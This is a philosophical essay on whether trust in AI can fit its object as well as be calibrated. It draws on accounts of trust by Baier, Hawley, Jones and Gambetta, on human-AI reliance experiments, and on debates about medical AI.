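# Whether trust in AI can be fitting as well as calibrated

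## What it means for trust to fit its object

Fitting trust is trust that its object merits. Suppose a woman who has to be up at six sets an alarm clock and expects it to ring. The clock works, so her expectation is correct. Another woman asks a friend to phone her at six and trusts him to do it. Her expectation is also correct if the phone rings, but her trust can still be misplaced. If the friend forgot about her and called at six only because he misdialled someone else's number, her trust in him was misplaced even though the phone rang when she expected it to.

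Engineers who study trust in artificial intelligence mostly want it to be calibrated, meaning that a person's confidence in a system matches how often the system succeeds. Philosophers who work on value and emotion use a different standard, fittingness, which they apply to fear, shame and admiration as well as to trust. It is unclear whether fittingness can apply to trust in a machine and, if it can, whether it amounts to anything more than calibration.

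Philosophers call a response "fitting" when its object merits it (*Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Dangerous things merit fear, shameful acts merit shame, and admirable people merit admiration. Philosophers call such properties evaluative because things that have them merit particular attitudes. Meriting an attitude is different from causing it, since a person can be lovable although nobody loves her, and crowds can admire a man who has done nothing admirable.

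Fittingness also depends on whose attitude it is. A shameful act merits shame from the person who did it, and perhaps from people close to her, whereas something awesome merits awe from anybody. Trust looks more like shame. The friend agreed to phone one particular person about one particular thing, so it would not be fitting for her neighbour to trust him to wake the whole street. Most philosophers of trust accordingly treat it as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another to do something. Saying only that a system "merits trust" leaves out whose trust it merits and for what.

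Whether an attitude is fitting also depends on its strength. Sam Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, describes a man who feels strong admiration for someone only slightly admirable, and a woman who feels only a little ashamed of something very shameful. Both attitudes have the right kind of object, but they are unfitting because their strength is out of proportion to it. In this respect fittingness looks much like calibration, since a person can trust too much by either standard. But calibrated trust has to match a rate of success, while fitting trust has to match how trustworthy the trusted party is. The dispute is over whether these are the same quantity.

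### Four questions about an attitude

Whether an attitude is fitting is a separate question from whether the person's evidence supports it, whether it is useful to her, and whether it is morally good for her to have it, although in easy cases all four questions have the same answer. *On the rationality of emotion regulation* (2021) describes a hiker stalked by a hungry mountain lion. Her fear is fitting because the lion is a real threat to her, and her evidence supports it because she can see the lion. Her fear also turns out to be useful, because it makes her tremble and drop a pot on a rock, and the noise scares the lion away.

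In unusual cases, an emotion can be supported by evidence, or be useful, without being fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion describes a swimmer who sees what looks like a shark beside her. It is actually a realistic replica that marine biologists are steering by remote control. Her evidence supports fear, but the fear is unfitting because nothing there is dangerous. The same entry describes a customer who wants to return used goods without a receipt and gets his way by shouting at a clerk. His anger is useful but unfitting, because the clerk has done nothing to merit it.

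An emotion can also fit its object and still be morally wrong to feel. A sexist joke may be funny, in which case amusement fits it, but laughing may still be wrong. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it is wrong to feel. According to a review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, there can be reasons of fit to be amused by a joke and moral reasons against it, and neither set removes the other. In Mason's example, a recently widowed parent may do wrong by feeling all the grief that the loss merits, because the children would suffer.

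The same applies to trust. If the friend has made such calls without fail for ten years but decided last night, for some private reason, to let her oversleep, her evidence supports trusting him, but he doesn't merit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust "justified" when it is rational, for instance because the person has good evidence, and "well-grounded" when the one she trusts really is trustworthy. Her trust in the friend is justified but not well-grounded. If someone trusts a stranger picked at random who happens to be trustworthy, that trust is well-grounded but not justified.

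Of the four, usefulness is the hardest to distinguish from merit. In a standard philosophical example, an evil demon will kill a woman unless she values a cup of mud. She seems to have an excellent reason to value the mud, even though it is only mud. The demon could also give her a reason to admire or despise someone who doesn't deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which adapts the mud case from the philosopher Roger Crisp, uses it to introduce the "wrong kind of reason". A reason is of the wrong kind if it supports having an attitude but does nothing to show that the object merits it.

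Philosophers disagree about whether the demon's threat is a reason to value the mud. Some say it is only a reason to want to value it, or to try. Others find that hard to believe, given that her life depends on it. Neither side thinks the threat makes the mud worth valuing. It is hard, however, to say in general which reasons are of the wrong kind. One early proposal was that reasons of the right kind come from facts about the object, and reasons of the wrong kind from facts about the attitude. A demon who will kill anyone who doesn't admire him is a counterexample, because his threat is a fact about him but doesn't make him admirable.

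If a clinic pays its staff extra for trusting a new scheduling program, they have a reason to trust it, but the payment has no bearing on whether the program merits their trust. The same is true if trusting the program would make everybody's work run more smoothly.

Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car even though they think he will quite likely abuse their trust, because they hope the gesture will make him more responsible over time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. The case is less clear because the parents' reason, unlike a bribe, is about the teenager, but it isn't evidence that he is trustworthy now.

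### Reliance and trust

The clock and the friend show why the word "trust" needs a careful definition. People rely on many things that they don't trust in any demanding sense. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of relying on the weather not to turn suddenly cold and on a chair to hold one up. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will work, or that someone will act, whatever the reason. On the philosopher Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, a person who relies on something happening plans around the supposition that it will, though she may have doubts.

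People can rely on other people in this thin way as well. The philosopher Katherine Hawley imagines a colleague who always brings too much lunch because he is bad at judging quantities. Someone who eats his leftovers every day relies on him. If he brings less one day, she goes hungry, but she has no complaint against him. In a second version, the two enjoy eating together, he tells her what he plans to bring, and she says she is looking forward to it. If he then turns up with nothing, it seems reasonable for her to feel betrayed and expect an apology.

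Many philosophers take that reaction as the sign of trust. Annette Baier, whose work shaped much of the later debate, held that a breach of trust is a betrayal, or at least a let-down, whereas a failure of mere reliance can only disappoint. An owner whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, even furious, but the clock hasn't betrayed her. The sign isn't perfect, because the parents who lent the car half expecting trouble may have no claim to feel betrayed when trouble comes.

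Trust, then, is reliance plus some further attitude toward the one relied on, though there is no agreement about what that attitude is. For Baier, trusting means relying on another person's goodwill. Critics answer that people trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and that a con artist relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. For Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has committed herself to doing it, and to rely on her to meet that commitment. Paul Faulkner distinguishes "predictive" trust, which is reliance together with a belief that the other will come through, from "affective" trust, which adds the expectation that the other ought to come through and will do so for that reason. The sociologist Diego Gambetta requires no further attitude and equates trust with a person's estimate of the probability that someone will perform a particular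 action.

Whether a machine can be trusted at all depends on which of these definitions we use. An alarm clock can be trusted in Gambetta's sense if his definition extends to things that aren't agents, but not in Baier's, because it has no goodwill to rely on. On Hawley's account, it depends on whether a machine can make a commitment. Two philosophers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether trust in AI makes sense just by picking different definitions, before looking at any AI system. Ferrario (2025) calls it "somewhat disheartening" that the argument over reliance and trust in AI was still going on at the end of 2025.

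### Why trust and trustworthiness have to match

Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, offers a way to narrow the choice among accounts of trust. She thinks philosophers have failed to converge on one because they test their accounts against intuitions about cases, and people's intuitions differ. For example, people disagree about whether depending on someone else's fear is trust or only reliance. She proposes also asking what trustworthiness is, because the two concepts constrain each other.

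Trust is a fitting response to trustworthiness, as fear is to danger. On one account, an attitude of this kind succeeds when it represents its object as having an evaluative property that the object really has. Fear succeeds when the thing is dangerous, and trust succeeds when the person is trustworthy. The relation also runs in the other direction, since to be trustworthy is to merit trust.

Trust and trustworthiness therefore have to be defined together. Suppose trust involves optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence, but trustworthiness requires only that he do what he is trusted to do, whatever his motive. Then a friend who makes the six o'clock wake-up call only because he fears the sleeper's brother counts as trustworthy. Her trust in him would have to count as fitting, even though it involves optimism about goodwill he lacks. The reverse pairing fails too. If trustworthiness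 requires integrity, but trust is only an expectation that things will turn out well, then a person who trusts an honest friend is responding only to his reliability and not to his integrity.

This can seem too hard-headed, because if only the trustworthy merit trust, the parents with the car seem to be making a mistake. The political theorist Russell Hardin accepts something like that conclusion. He thinks that trusting someone just is believing that he is trustworthy, and that trusting on any basis other than evidence repeats the error of Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God for the sake of the reward. Jones replies that the conclusion doesn't follow from the claim about fit, because whether trust fits its object and whether it is justified all things considered are different questions. The parents' trust may misrepresent their son as he is now and still be sensible. She doesn't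 decide whether trust in the untrustworthy is ever justified, and her argument for matching doesn't depend on the answer. Her reply seems right, and the cases of the shark and the demon require the same distinction.

The matching rule is weaker than it may seem, however. It forbids mixed pairs but allows an undemanding notion of trust together with an undemanding notion of trustworthiness. Someone can follow Jones's rule and still hold that trusting an AI system is only estimating its chance of success, and that a trustworthy system is only one that succeeds. The rule does block switching from one pair to the other partway through an argument. For example, a developer might show that a system nearly always does its job, call it trustworthy on that ground, and conclude that users are right to trust it as they would trust a friend. That conclusion requires a more demanding notion of trustworthiness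 than the one the evidence supports.

Jones has a separate argument against the undemanding pair. If any motive counts, then fear, habit, vanity and virtue all make a person trustworthy, and trustworthy people have nothing in common except being apt to do the thing in question. Such a concept explains nothing, and nobody could work out how to encourage the quality it names. The argument is persuasive about people but has less force for machines, where a buyer may want to know precisely whether the machine is apt to do its task. Jones could reply that "reliable" already means this, and that calling the machine trustworthy as well adds nothing. She proposes that trustworthy people, beyond being reliable, treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), which draws partly on her work, argues that narrow AI systems cannot be responsive to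 trust and that people should direct their trust elsewhere.

Writers on AI often use the language of merit and the language of calibration interchangeably. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025), a scheme for informing users about a system's trustworthiness, holds that users should trust a model as much as it deserves and no more. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), automation researchers call trust appropriate, calibrated or warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, which they typically test by varying a tool's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers call calibrated trust "well-grounded trust".

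Trust can be calibrated without being well grounded. Well-grounded trust requires a trustworthy object, but a person can be perfectly calibrated about a system that hardly ever works by having hardly any confidence in it. Even when a system is reliable, calibrated confidence in it would amount to well-grounded trust only if being trustworthy consisted in succeeding often enough. Baier, Hawley and Jones all deny this about people, but it might be true of machines. Or machines might have some other property, neither goodwill nor a mere success rate, that merits trust. The question is therefore whether any AI system has a property that merits trust, and whether that is a different matter from the accuracy of our confidence in the system.

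## A decision aid whose user has perfectly calibrated trust

A clerk at an insurance company decides whether each claim falls under the customer's policy, and a computer program advises her. The program is right on 80 of 100 claims. It gets 54 of the 60 easy claims right (90%) and 26 of the 40 hard ones (65%). The clerk gives it an 80% chance of being right on every claim, easy or hard. Her confidence matches the program's overall success rate, so her trust is perfectly calibrated overall. But she underestimates the program's accuracy by ten percentage points on easy claims and overestimates it by fifteen on hard ones, and these errors cancel out across the 100 claims.

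In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people working with automatic machinery, Lee and See tried to explain why people rely on machines too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. But operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost whatever benefit they offered.

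Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Resolution is how finely her trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor when a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. Specificity is the degree to which she trusts each function of the machine separately and adjusts her trust as the machine's capability changes from moment to moment.

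The clerk's trust has no resolution, because she is equally confident in the program whether its success rate is 65% or 90%. It also has little specificity, because she trusts the program as a whole. A colleague who expects 82% on easy claims and 77% on hard ones has more specificity, since he separates the two, but his resolution is still poor. His expectations also average 80%. If hard claims pile up over the weekend, the program will do worse on Mondays, a drop that the clerk won't expect and her colleague will underestimate.

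Averages can hide worse mistakes than these. Someone who expects the aid to be right on 70% of easy claims and 95% of hard ones is wrong about which are easier for it, but his average is also 80%. He would fail the stricter test that statisticians usually use for calibration, which requires that about 70% of the cases to which he gives 70% turn out right. In his case, 90% do. The clerk passes this test too, because she gives every claim 80% and 80% of them turn out right.

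### What poor resolution costs

Whether the clerk's poor resolution does any harm depends on what else she has to go on. Suppose she makes up her own mind about each claim before looking at the advice, and that on her own she is right 76 times, on 46 of the easy claims and 30 of the hard ones. The 100 claims might then divide like this:

| | Both right | Only the program right | Only the clerk right | Both wrong |
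|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy claims (60) | 40 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Hard claims (40) | 18 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

A clerk who knows only that the program scores 80 and she scores 76 should take its answer whenever they disagree, which gets her 80 claims right. If she could tell the hard claims from the easy ones, she would get 84 right by taking the program's answer on the easy claims and keeping her own on the hard ones.

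Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it isn't. By that definition, even the clerk who scores 84 makes fourteen mistakes. She accepts wrong advice on six easy claims and rejects correct advice on eight hard ones, although nobody with her information could have done better. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition confuses misjudging how good the AI is with failing to see when it is better than oneself.

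They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. (When the answers agree, we can't tell which one she followed.) The appropriate level is that of a perfectly rational person with the same information. In the clerk's case, that person would take the program's answer in 20 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate level is 50%.

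Guo and colleagues then divide what a person loses into two parts. Reliance loss is the gap between the best possible score and the best score possible when taking the advice as often as she does. Discrimination loss is the gap between that second score and her actual score. They express both as fractions of what a rational person gains by combining the two judgements instead of always following the better one. Here that gain is 84 − 80 = 4 claims.

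The clerk takes the program's answer in all 40 disagreements. She scores 80, the most anyone can score by doing that, so her reliance loss is (84 − 80) / 4 = 1 and her discrimination loss is zero. Suppose a colleague with the same abilities tosses a coin at every disagreement. On average he takes the program's answer 20 times in 40, which is the appropriate rate, so he has no reliance loss. But he often takes it on the wrong claims, so he averages 78 instead of the 80 he would get by always taking it, and his discrimination loss is (84 − 78) / 4 = 1.5.

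These names describe choices, not their causes. The clerk relies too much because she can't tell hard claims from easy ones, yet her discrimination loss is zero. Someone who read only the measurements might tell her to trust the program less on every claim, which would make her worse off unless she also learned where to trust it less.

The distinction changes how we should interpret some experiments. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice didn't improve their scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations led people to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people had taken the advice too often, but that nearly all of the gap between their scores and the best possible score came from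 taking it on the wrong questions. Their main estimate of the best possible score was generous, which inflates the gap, but a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions. A better sense of the AI's overall accuracy would therefore have barely helped those participants.

### Trust with the right cause

Suppose the clerk bases her 80% estimate on the program's elegant, fast screen, because in her experience software like that works. Her estimate is correct, but she would have made the same one if the program were terrible. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call this kind of trust unwarranted.

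On their account, trusting an AI system means believing that it will keep to a contract (an explicit or implicit understanding of what it should do) and accepting the risk that it won't. They adapt the idea from Hawley, for whom trusting someone involves relying on her to meet a commitment. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping to it. A person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes that trust, so that a change in what the system can do would change how much she trusts it.

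Their own example also involves a screen. A large budget tends to pay for both a good interface and a good model, so the quality of one is some evidence of the quality of the other. But making the model worse would not change the interface, so it would not change any trust that came from the interface. Such trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and always performs as the user expects.

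Trust also has to be about a particular contract, since the clerk's program could be good at judging claims and bad at keeping customers' records private. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time but is right more often on certain kinds of input. An explanation that reveals this pattern gives people more reason to trust the model on those inputs, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness requires the user to be able to see what separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and isn't really about its general performance. The clerk can't see that difference.

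Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and measuring the trust again. The experimenter might handicap the model, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. One could test the clerk by replacing her program with one that gets only 60% of claims right, without changing the screen. If she still expects 80% after a month of seeing how her claims turn out, her trust was never warranted.

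If the clerk's 80% confidence came from monthly accuracy reports, it would fall when the next report arrived, unless someone had forged the reports. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* uses this possibility to illustrate trust that is justified but not well-grounded. The clerk would have a good reason for her confidence, but the forger could keep writing "80%" however accurate the program was.

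The test measures how sensitive the clerk's trust is, not how accurate it is. If the program's success rate drops from 80% to 60% and her confidence drops from 80% to 10%, her trust has responded strongly but is now badly calibrated. The trust of the clerk who likes the screen is calibrated but unwarranted. Warrant is therefore a further requirement, but it concerns why the clerk trusts the program, not why the program succeeds. The friend who made the wake-up call didn't merit trust, whatever had caused the sleeper to trust him, because he had called only by misdialling.

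### Experiments with language models

People who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem prone to both of the clerk's faults. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) gave people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with varying explanations. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, especially when the explanations were long. Unless the longer explanations came with better answers, their length was as poor a reason for trust as the elegant screen. When the style of an explanation matched the model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

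Getting people to rely on a model in the right places is harder. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a randomized online experiment with 400 people. Each answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas in one glass jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and answered again. The experimenters prepared good and bad advice in advance and assigned it at random. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 20% of their pay for correct answers, both before and after seeing the advice.

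One group saw the advice as it was. A second group also saw a disclaimer encouraging them to check it, and a third saw highlighting on the words about which the model was least certain. A fourth received guidance and had to work out the answer from it themselves. These measures generally made people rely less on bad advice but also less on good advice, so their reliance was no more appropriate overall. The exception was the disclaimer, the simplest measure, which made reliance more appropriate on the LSAT questions but not on the jars. The highlighting had the least effect on reliance. Working out the answer made people better at sticking to their own judgement, but it took them significantly longer.

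Participants' confidence was also miscalibrated. It rose more after they chose wrongly between the advice and their own answer than after they chose correctly.

Bo and colleagues used the definition of appropriate reliance that Guo and colleagues criticise. They also gave people only two questions of each kind and chose the advice at random, so nobody could have formed a well-founded estimate of how often the advice was right. The experiment is better evidence about whether people can judge a single piece of advice on its merits than about calibration over many cases. Since the experimenters made some of the advice wrong on purpose, newer and more accurate models don't undermine the finding, though they may make wrong advice rarer.

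Showing uncertainty in more detail isn't an obvious remedy either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that the level of detail significantly changes how people check a model's answers, and can lead them to rely more on the model and its uncertainty cues. A user who relies on those cues to decide when to doubt the model then needs calibrated trust in the cues instead of the answers.

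Researchers running any of these experiments have to decide what to measure. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, distinguishes between a system's actual trustworthiness, how trustworthy it seems, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour. The attitude and the behaviour can diverge. In one study the review describes, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

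Trust may not be a single quantity. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them on the questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. The answers didn't fit a single scale from distrust to trust. They fitted better when trust and distrust were treated as separate, so that someone could have a good deal of both. If that is right, no single number represents how much a person trusts a system, and it's unclear what should match the system's success rate. But the questionnaire's wording may explain the result, because its seven items about trust are worded positively and its five about distrust negatively, and people's answers sometimes divide along the wording alone.

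### Subtracting trustworthiness from trust

Some engineers want a system to measure miscalibrated trust while a person is using it. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that keeps running estimates of its own trustworthiness and of the user's trust, both between 0 and 1. It classifies the user as over-trusting if her trust exceeds its trustworthiness by more than a set threshold, and as under-trusting if her trust falls short by more than that amount. The threshold is 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

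The system estimates trustworthiness by dividing belief among three possibilities: the chatbot is trustworthy, it is untrustworthy, or the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The estimate is the "trustworthy" share plus half of the "undecided" share. At the start these shares are 0.85 and 0.15, which gives 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925. The starting estimate is based on the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice benchmark. During the session, an observer marks events as good or bad signs and rates how serious they are, and the system uses these ratings to update the three shares.

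The system bases about 85% of its estimate of the user's trust on whether she accepts or rejects each response. The rest comes from her own ratings, such as how reliable and predictable she finds the output. The system again adds a share of the undecided part to belief, the part that favours trust. If belief were 0.5, the undecided part 0.3 and the user's starting inclination to trust 0.5, her trust would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

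In one session, a person without legal training began with a trust score of 0.658. The chatbot's score was 0.925, so the system classed him as under-trusting before he typed anything. The experimenters then secretly introduced flaws into the chatbot's responses. After two flawed responses, its score was 0.492 while his trust had risen to 0.876, so he now over-trusted it by 0.384. One step later, his trust fell to 0.650.

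Ding and colleagues introduced flaws into a chatbot and watched what happened to users' trust, which is very close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose. Over 144 recorded steps with 15 participants, they degraded the chatbot 25 times, and in 16 of those cases the estimate of human trust didn't change. A standing warning to check the output, used on its own, also left trust unchanged in 21 of the 26 steps at which people were over-trusting. Taken at face value, the results mean that most of these people's trust was unwarranted. But the estimate depends heavily on whether they accepted a response, and someone may notice a flaw and accept the response anyway because the rest of it is useful. Ding and colleagues also designed the study to test their system, not to draw conclusions about users in general.

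They also acknowledge that the system does not observe the chatbot's actual trustworthiness. To get the chatbot's score, the other half of the subtraction, they combined an observer's opinions of selected events, using formulas they chose because the results looked plausible. The score's starting value comes from a general exam that may have little to do with employment law. In all six cases where the chatbot corrected a mistake while a user was over-trusting it, the gap narrowed, because a correction counts as evidence of trustworthiness and raises the chatbot's score. The user's trust rose in three of those cases.

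Better data could fix much of this, but the subtraction rests on the philosophical assumption that a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness are amounts of the same thing. In this system, both are estimates of the probability that the chatbot is trustworthy.

### If trust is only a probability

Gambetta's definition would justify that assumption. If trusting someone is just assigning a probability to what he will do, trust can go wrong only in the ways that such estimates do. Economists have often taken a similar view. Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* describes their concept of trust as part of a purely calculative theory of behaviour, in which people assign subjective probabilities to what others will do.

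There are good reasons to stop here. On this view the clerk isn't a counterexample to calibration, because the fault in her trust is that her estimates for easy and hard claims are wrong, which better estimates would fix. The view also explains why a bonus for trusting a program is the wrong kind of reason to trust it, since the bonus doesn't make the program more likely to be right. It requires no speculation about whether software has motives, and it makes trust testable, as in the experiments above, however imperfect they are. If Gambetta is right, calling trust fitting just means that the estimate is accurate.

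Jones objected that this view treats fear, habit and goodwill alike, and so doesn't explain why anyone acts. Machines with the same success rate can also differ in why they succeed. Two claims programs could have identical records, each getting 54 right out of 60 and 26 out of 40, even though one compares each claim with the wording of the policy and the other relies on a pattern that claims from certain branch offices are usually valid. Calibrated trust in the two would be the same until the company reorganised its branches and the second program began to fail. Jacovi and colleagues allow for such differences by distinguishing trust based on a system's observed behaviour from trust based on its reasoning. A user might reasonably want to know, for example, that a model isn't deciding by the number of commas in a text.

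Engineers recognised this from the start. Lee and See say people base their trust in a machine on three things: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers made it. They compare purpose to benevolence in a person. But their chart of calibration plots trust against a single axis, "automation capability", with "trustworthiness" in brackets beneath it.

A defender of the probability view can reply that process and purpose matter as evidence. Someone who knows that a program relies on branch offices should expect it to fail after a reorganisation, and if she does, her estimates will be accurate. Her estimates don't have to include the causes of a success, just as a forecast of rain doesn't have to distinguish showers from storms.

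This reply seems to work for the two programs. If the company guaranteed that its branches would never change, both programs would keep the same record forever, and it's hard to see why the clerk should trust one more than the other to get claims right. The reply works less well for people. Suppose two women are equally certain that a friend will phone at six, but one woman's friend calls out of affection and the other's calls only because he is afraid of her brother. Most of us would say that only the first woman has a friend she can trust. Jones's objection therefore applies to AI only if some property of an AI system can matter to its users' trust without affecting how likely the system is to succeed.

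Ordinary usage gives some support to the idea that trust in AI is more than an estimate. According to Everett and colleagues, people judge AI systems by whether they seem ethical and sincere as well as by how well they perform, and a system can be highly capable but deceptive. They also report a preprint in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", although the moon is very predictable. Gambetta could answer that his definition concerns what agents will do, and the moon doesn't do anything in that sense. The finding also concerns how people talk about AI, and they may be wrong to talk that way.

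### When nobody knows the right answer

The clerk's example depends on somebody knowing that the program was right 80 times. Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers now apply calibration to many decisions where nobody has such a count. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, and she takes it, but it has no trees to shelter her from the rain. She slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was accurate, but it is unclear whether she made a good decision.

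They argue that calibration requires someone who can tell whether the AI was correct, and often nobody can. It also requires a fixed standard, but an AI system may change what its users believe or want. Suppose the clerk's policies require customers to take "reasonable care". After a year with the program, she may have come to read that phrase as the program applies it. Its success rate will then have risen by her own standard, even though the program has not changed, and her increased trust in it will look perfectly calibrated.

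They also think that calibration takes the decision as given. The hiker used the tool to find out which path was shorter, but she might have done better to ask which path was safer, or whether to wait for the fog to clear. She has to decide more than whether to accept the tool's answer, and measuring her trust in it doesn't show whether she was asking the right question.

Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formalisation, such as the one Guo and colleagues provide. They answer that the formalisation works because it assumes the knowledge that is missing. To calculate that the clerk could have scored 84, we had to know which answers were right, what each right answer was worth and what information she had. We know none of this beforehand in the hiker's case. They cite the statistician Leonard Savage, who considered it ridiculous to apply expected utility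 theory where people can't list the possible states of the world and their consequences.

In hindsight, it is easy to add trees, rain and the risk of falling to the formal problem, but the hiker at the fork has no such list. The objection is limited, though, since Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined decisions and don't claim that trust is irrelevant to other decisions. The hiker's fall also doesn't show that her trust was mistaken. She trusted the tool to find the shorter path, and it did. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the tool fulfilled its contract.

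The hiker would probably have trusted a human guide for more than that. People expect a guide to mention that the shorter path is exposed, even if they asked only which path was shorter, because they trust the guide to notice what they forgot to ask about. A success rate can't measure this trust until somebody decides which questions to count, and the hiker is relying on the guide to help decide that.

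## Medical AI and the view that only agents can be trusted

Patients usually trust a doctor for more than the answer to one question, as the hiker would have trusted a guide. Suppose a clinic photographs a diabetic woman's retinas every year to check for retinopathy, blood vessel damage that can cause blindness. Her eye doctor misses 8 of every 100 cases. A new program misses 3 and gives no more false alarms than he does. She knows this and is happy to let the program decide. Her confidence matches the program's record and is based on it, so her trust is both calibrated and warranted, and she doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

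Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on a medical AI system, but that it is not a proper object of trust and cannot be trustworthy. Anyone who trusts one is therefore mistaken about what kind of thing it is. His example of mere reliance is a burglar who plans a break-in for the hours when the owner is always out. He contrasts this with the trust of a patient in pain who is confident that the GP who has supported him for fifteen years will help.

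Hatherley thinks little changes as long as a program is only another instrument, like a thermometer, because the patient still trusts the doctor who interprets the reading. He worries about programs that outperform doctors. He argues that a doctor who knows of a more accurate source ought to defer to it, and that the patient's trust then moves from the doctor to a system that cannot merit it. There was little evidence for such systems when he wrote. He cites a review in which a search for studies comparing doctors with deep-learning systems returned 31,587 articles, and only 14 of them tested both on the same data, though his argument requires only that a program could outperform doctors.

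A doctor's deference to an AI program doesn't seem enough to displace a patient's trust in the doctor. A GP who sends a blood sample to a laboratory defers to the result, but her patient can still trust her to choose a good laboratory and explain what the result means. Hatherley's argument is stronger if the doctor can't tell when the program is wrong, because deferring then takes little judgement.

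Even if the patient still trusts her doctor, she may say that she trusts the program too. Hatherley thinks every familiar account of trust rules out trusting the program. This is an overstatement, since Gambetta's familiar account might allow it. *Medical AI* (2024), a reply to Hatherley, also points to at least one account of trust between agents on which medical AI can be trustworthy. But most philosophers think that trust requires more than reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call this further requirement the "extra factor", and Hatherley's argument depends on what it is.

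### Goodwill

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. She imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves, but customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but they can rely on the shoppers' fear of the new security guards. They can rely on the shopkeeper to be careful because he cares about his profits, and they may also trust him not to want them harmed. Baier first defines trust as accepting being vulnerable to another person's ill will, or lack of goodwill, without expecting either.

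The trusted person also needs some judgement, because trusting her with something usually means letting her decide how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well.

The retinal program has neither goodwill nor ill will toward the patient, so she is vulnerable to its errors but has no attitude of its to depend on. She is in much the same position as Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. Baier writes that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down.

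Goodwill may be too much to require even of doctors. Jones, whose early account of trust also relied on goodwill, criticises the idea in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*. If goodwill means friendly feelings, requiring it excludes people who merit trust, since someone can be in a foul mood and still come through for those counting on her. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it means only having some good motive. The program's lack of goodwill therefore doesn't settle whether it can be trusted, because a surly but excellent doctor may lack it too.

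### Commitment

Hawley's account, on which trusting someone means relying on her to meet a commitment, doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, which criticises and then repairs this account, explains that Hawley counts commitments that people never stated, that come with a job, or that they would rather not have. But trust and distrust are appropriate only where there is some commitment. Hawley imagines two armed strangers who meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows that anything goes. Neither has promised to let the other live, so neither trust nor distrust is appropriate, however confident one of them is that the other won't shoot.

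The eye doctor's job commits him to examining the photographs carefully. The fact that the program does the same job doesn't show that it has the same commitment. A bookshelf has a job too, but on Hawley's view we only rely on it to hold the books. We don't think it is committed to holding them, and we don't blame it if it falls off the wall. Jacovi and colleagues, who adapted Hawley's idea, say that an AI system has a contract to keep. But only the people who build, sell and use the system could have undertaken to keep it.

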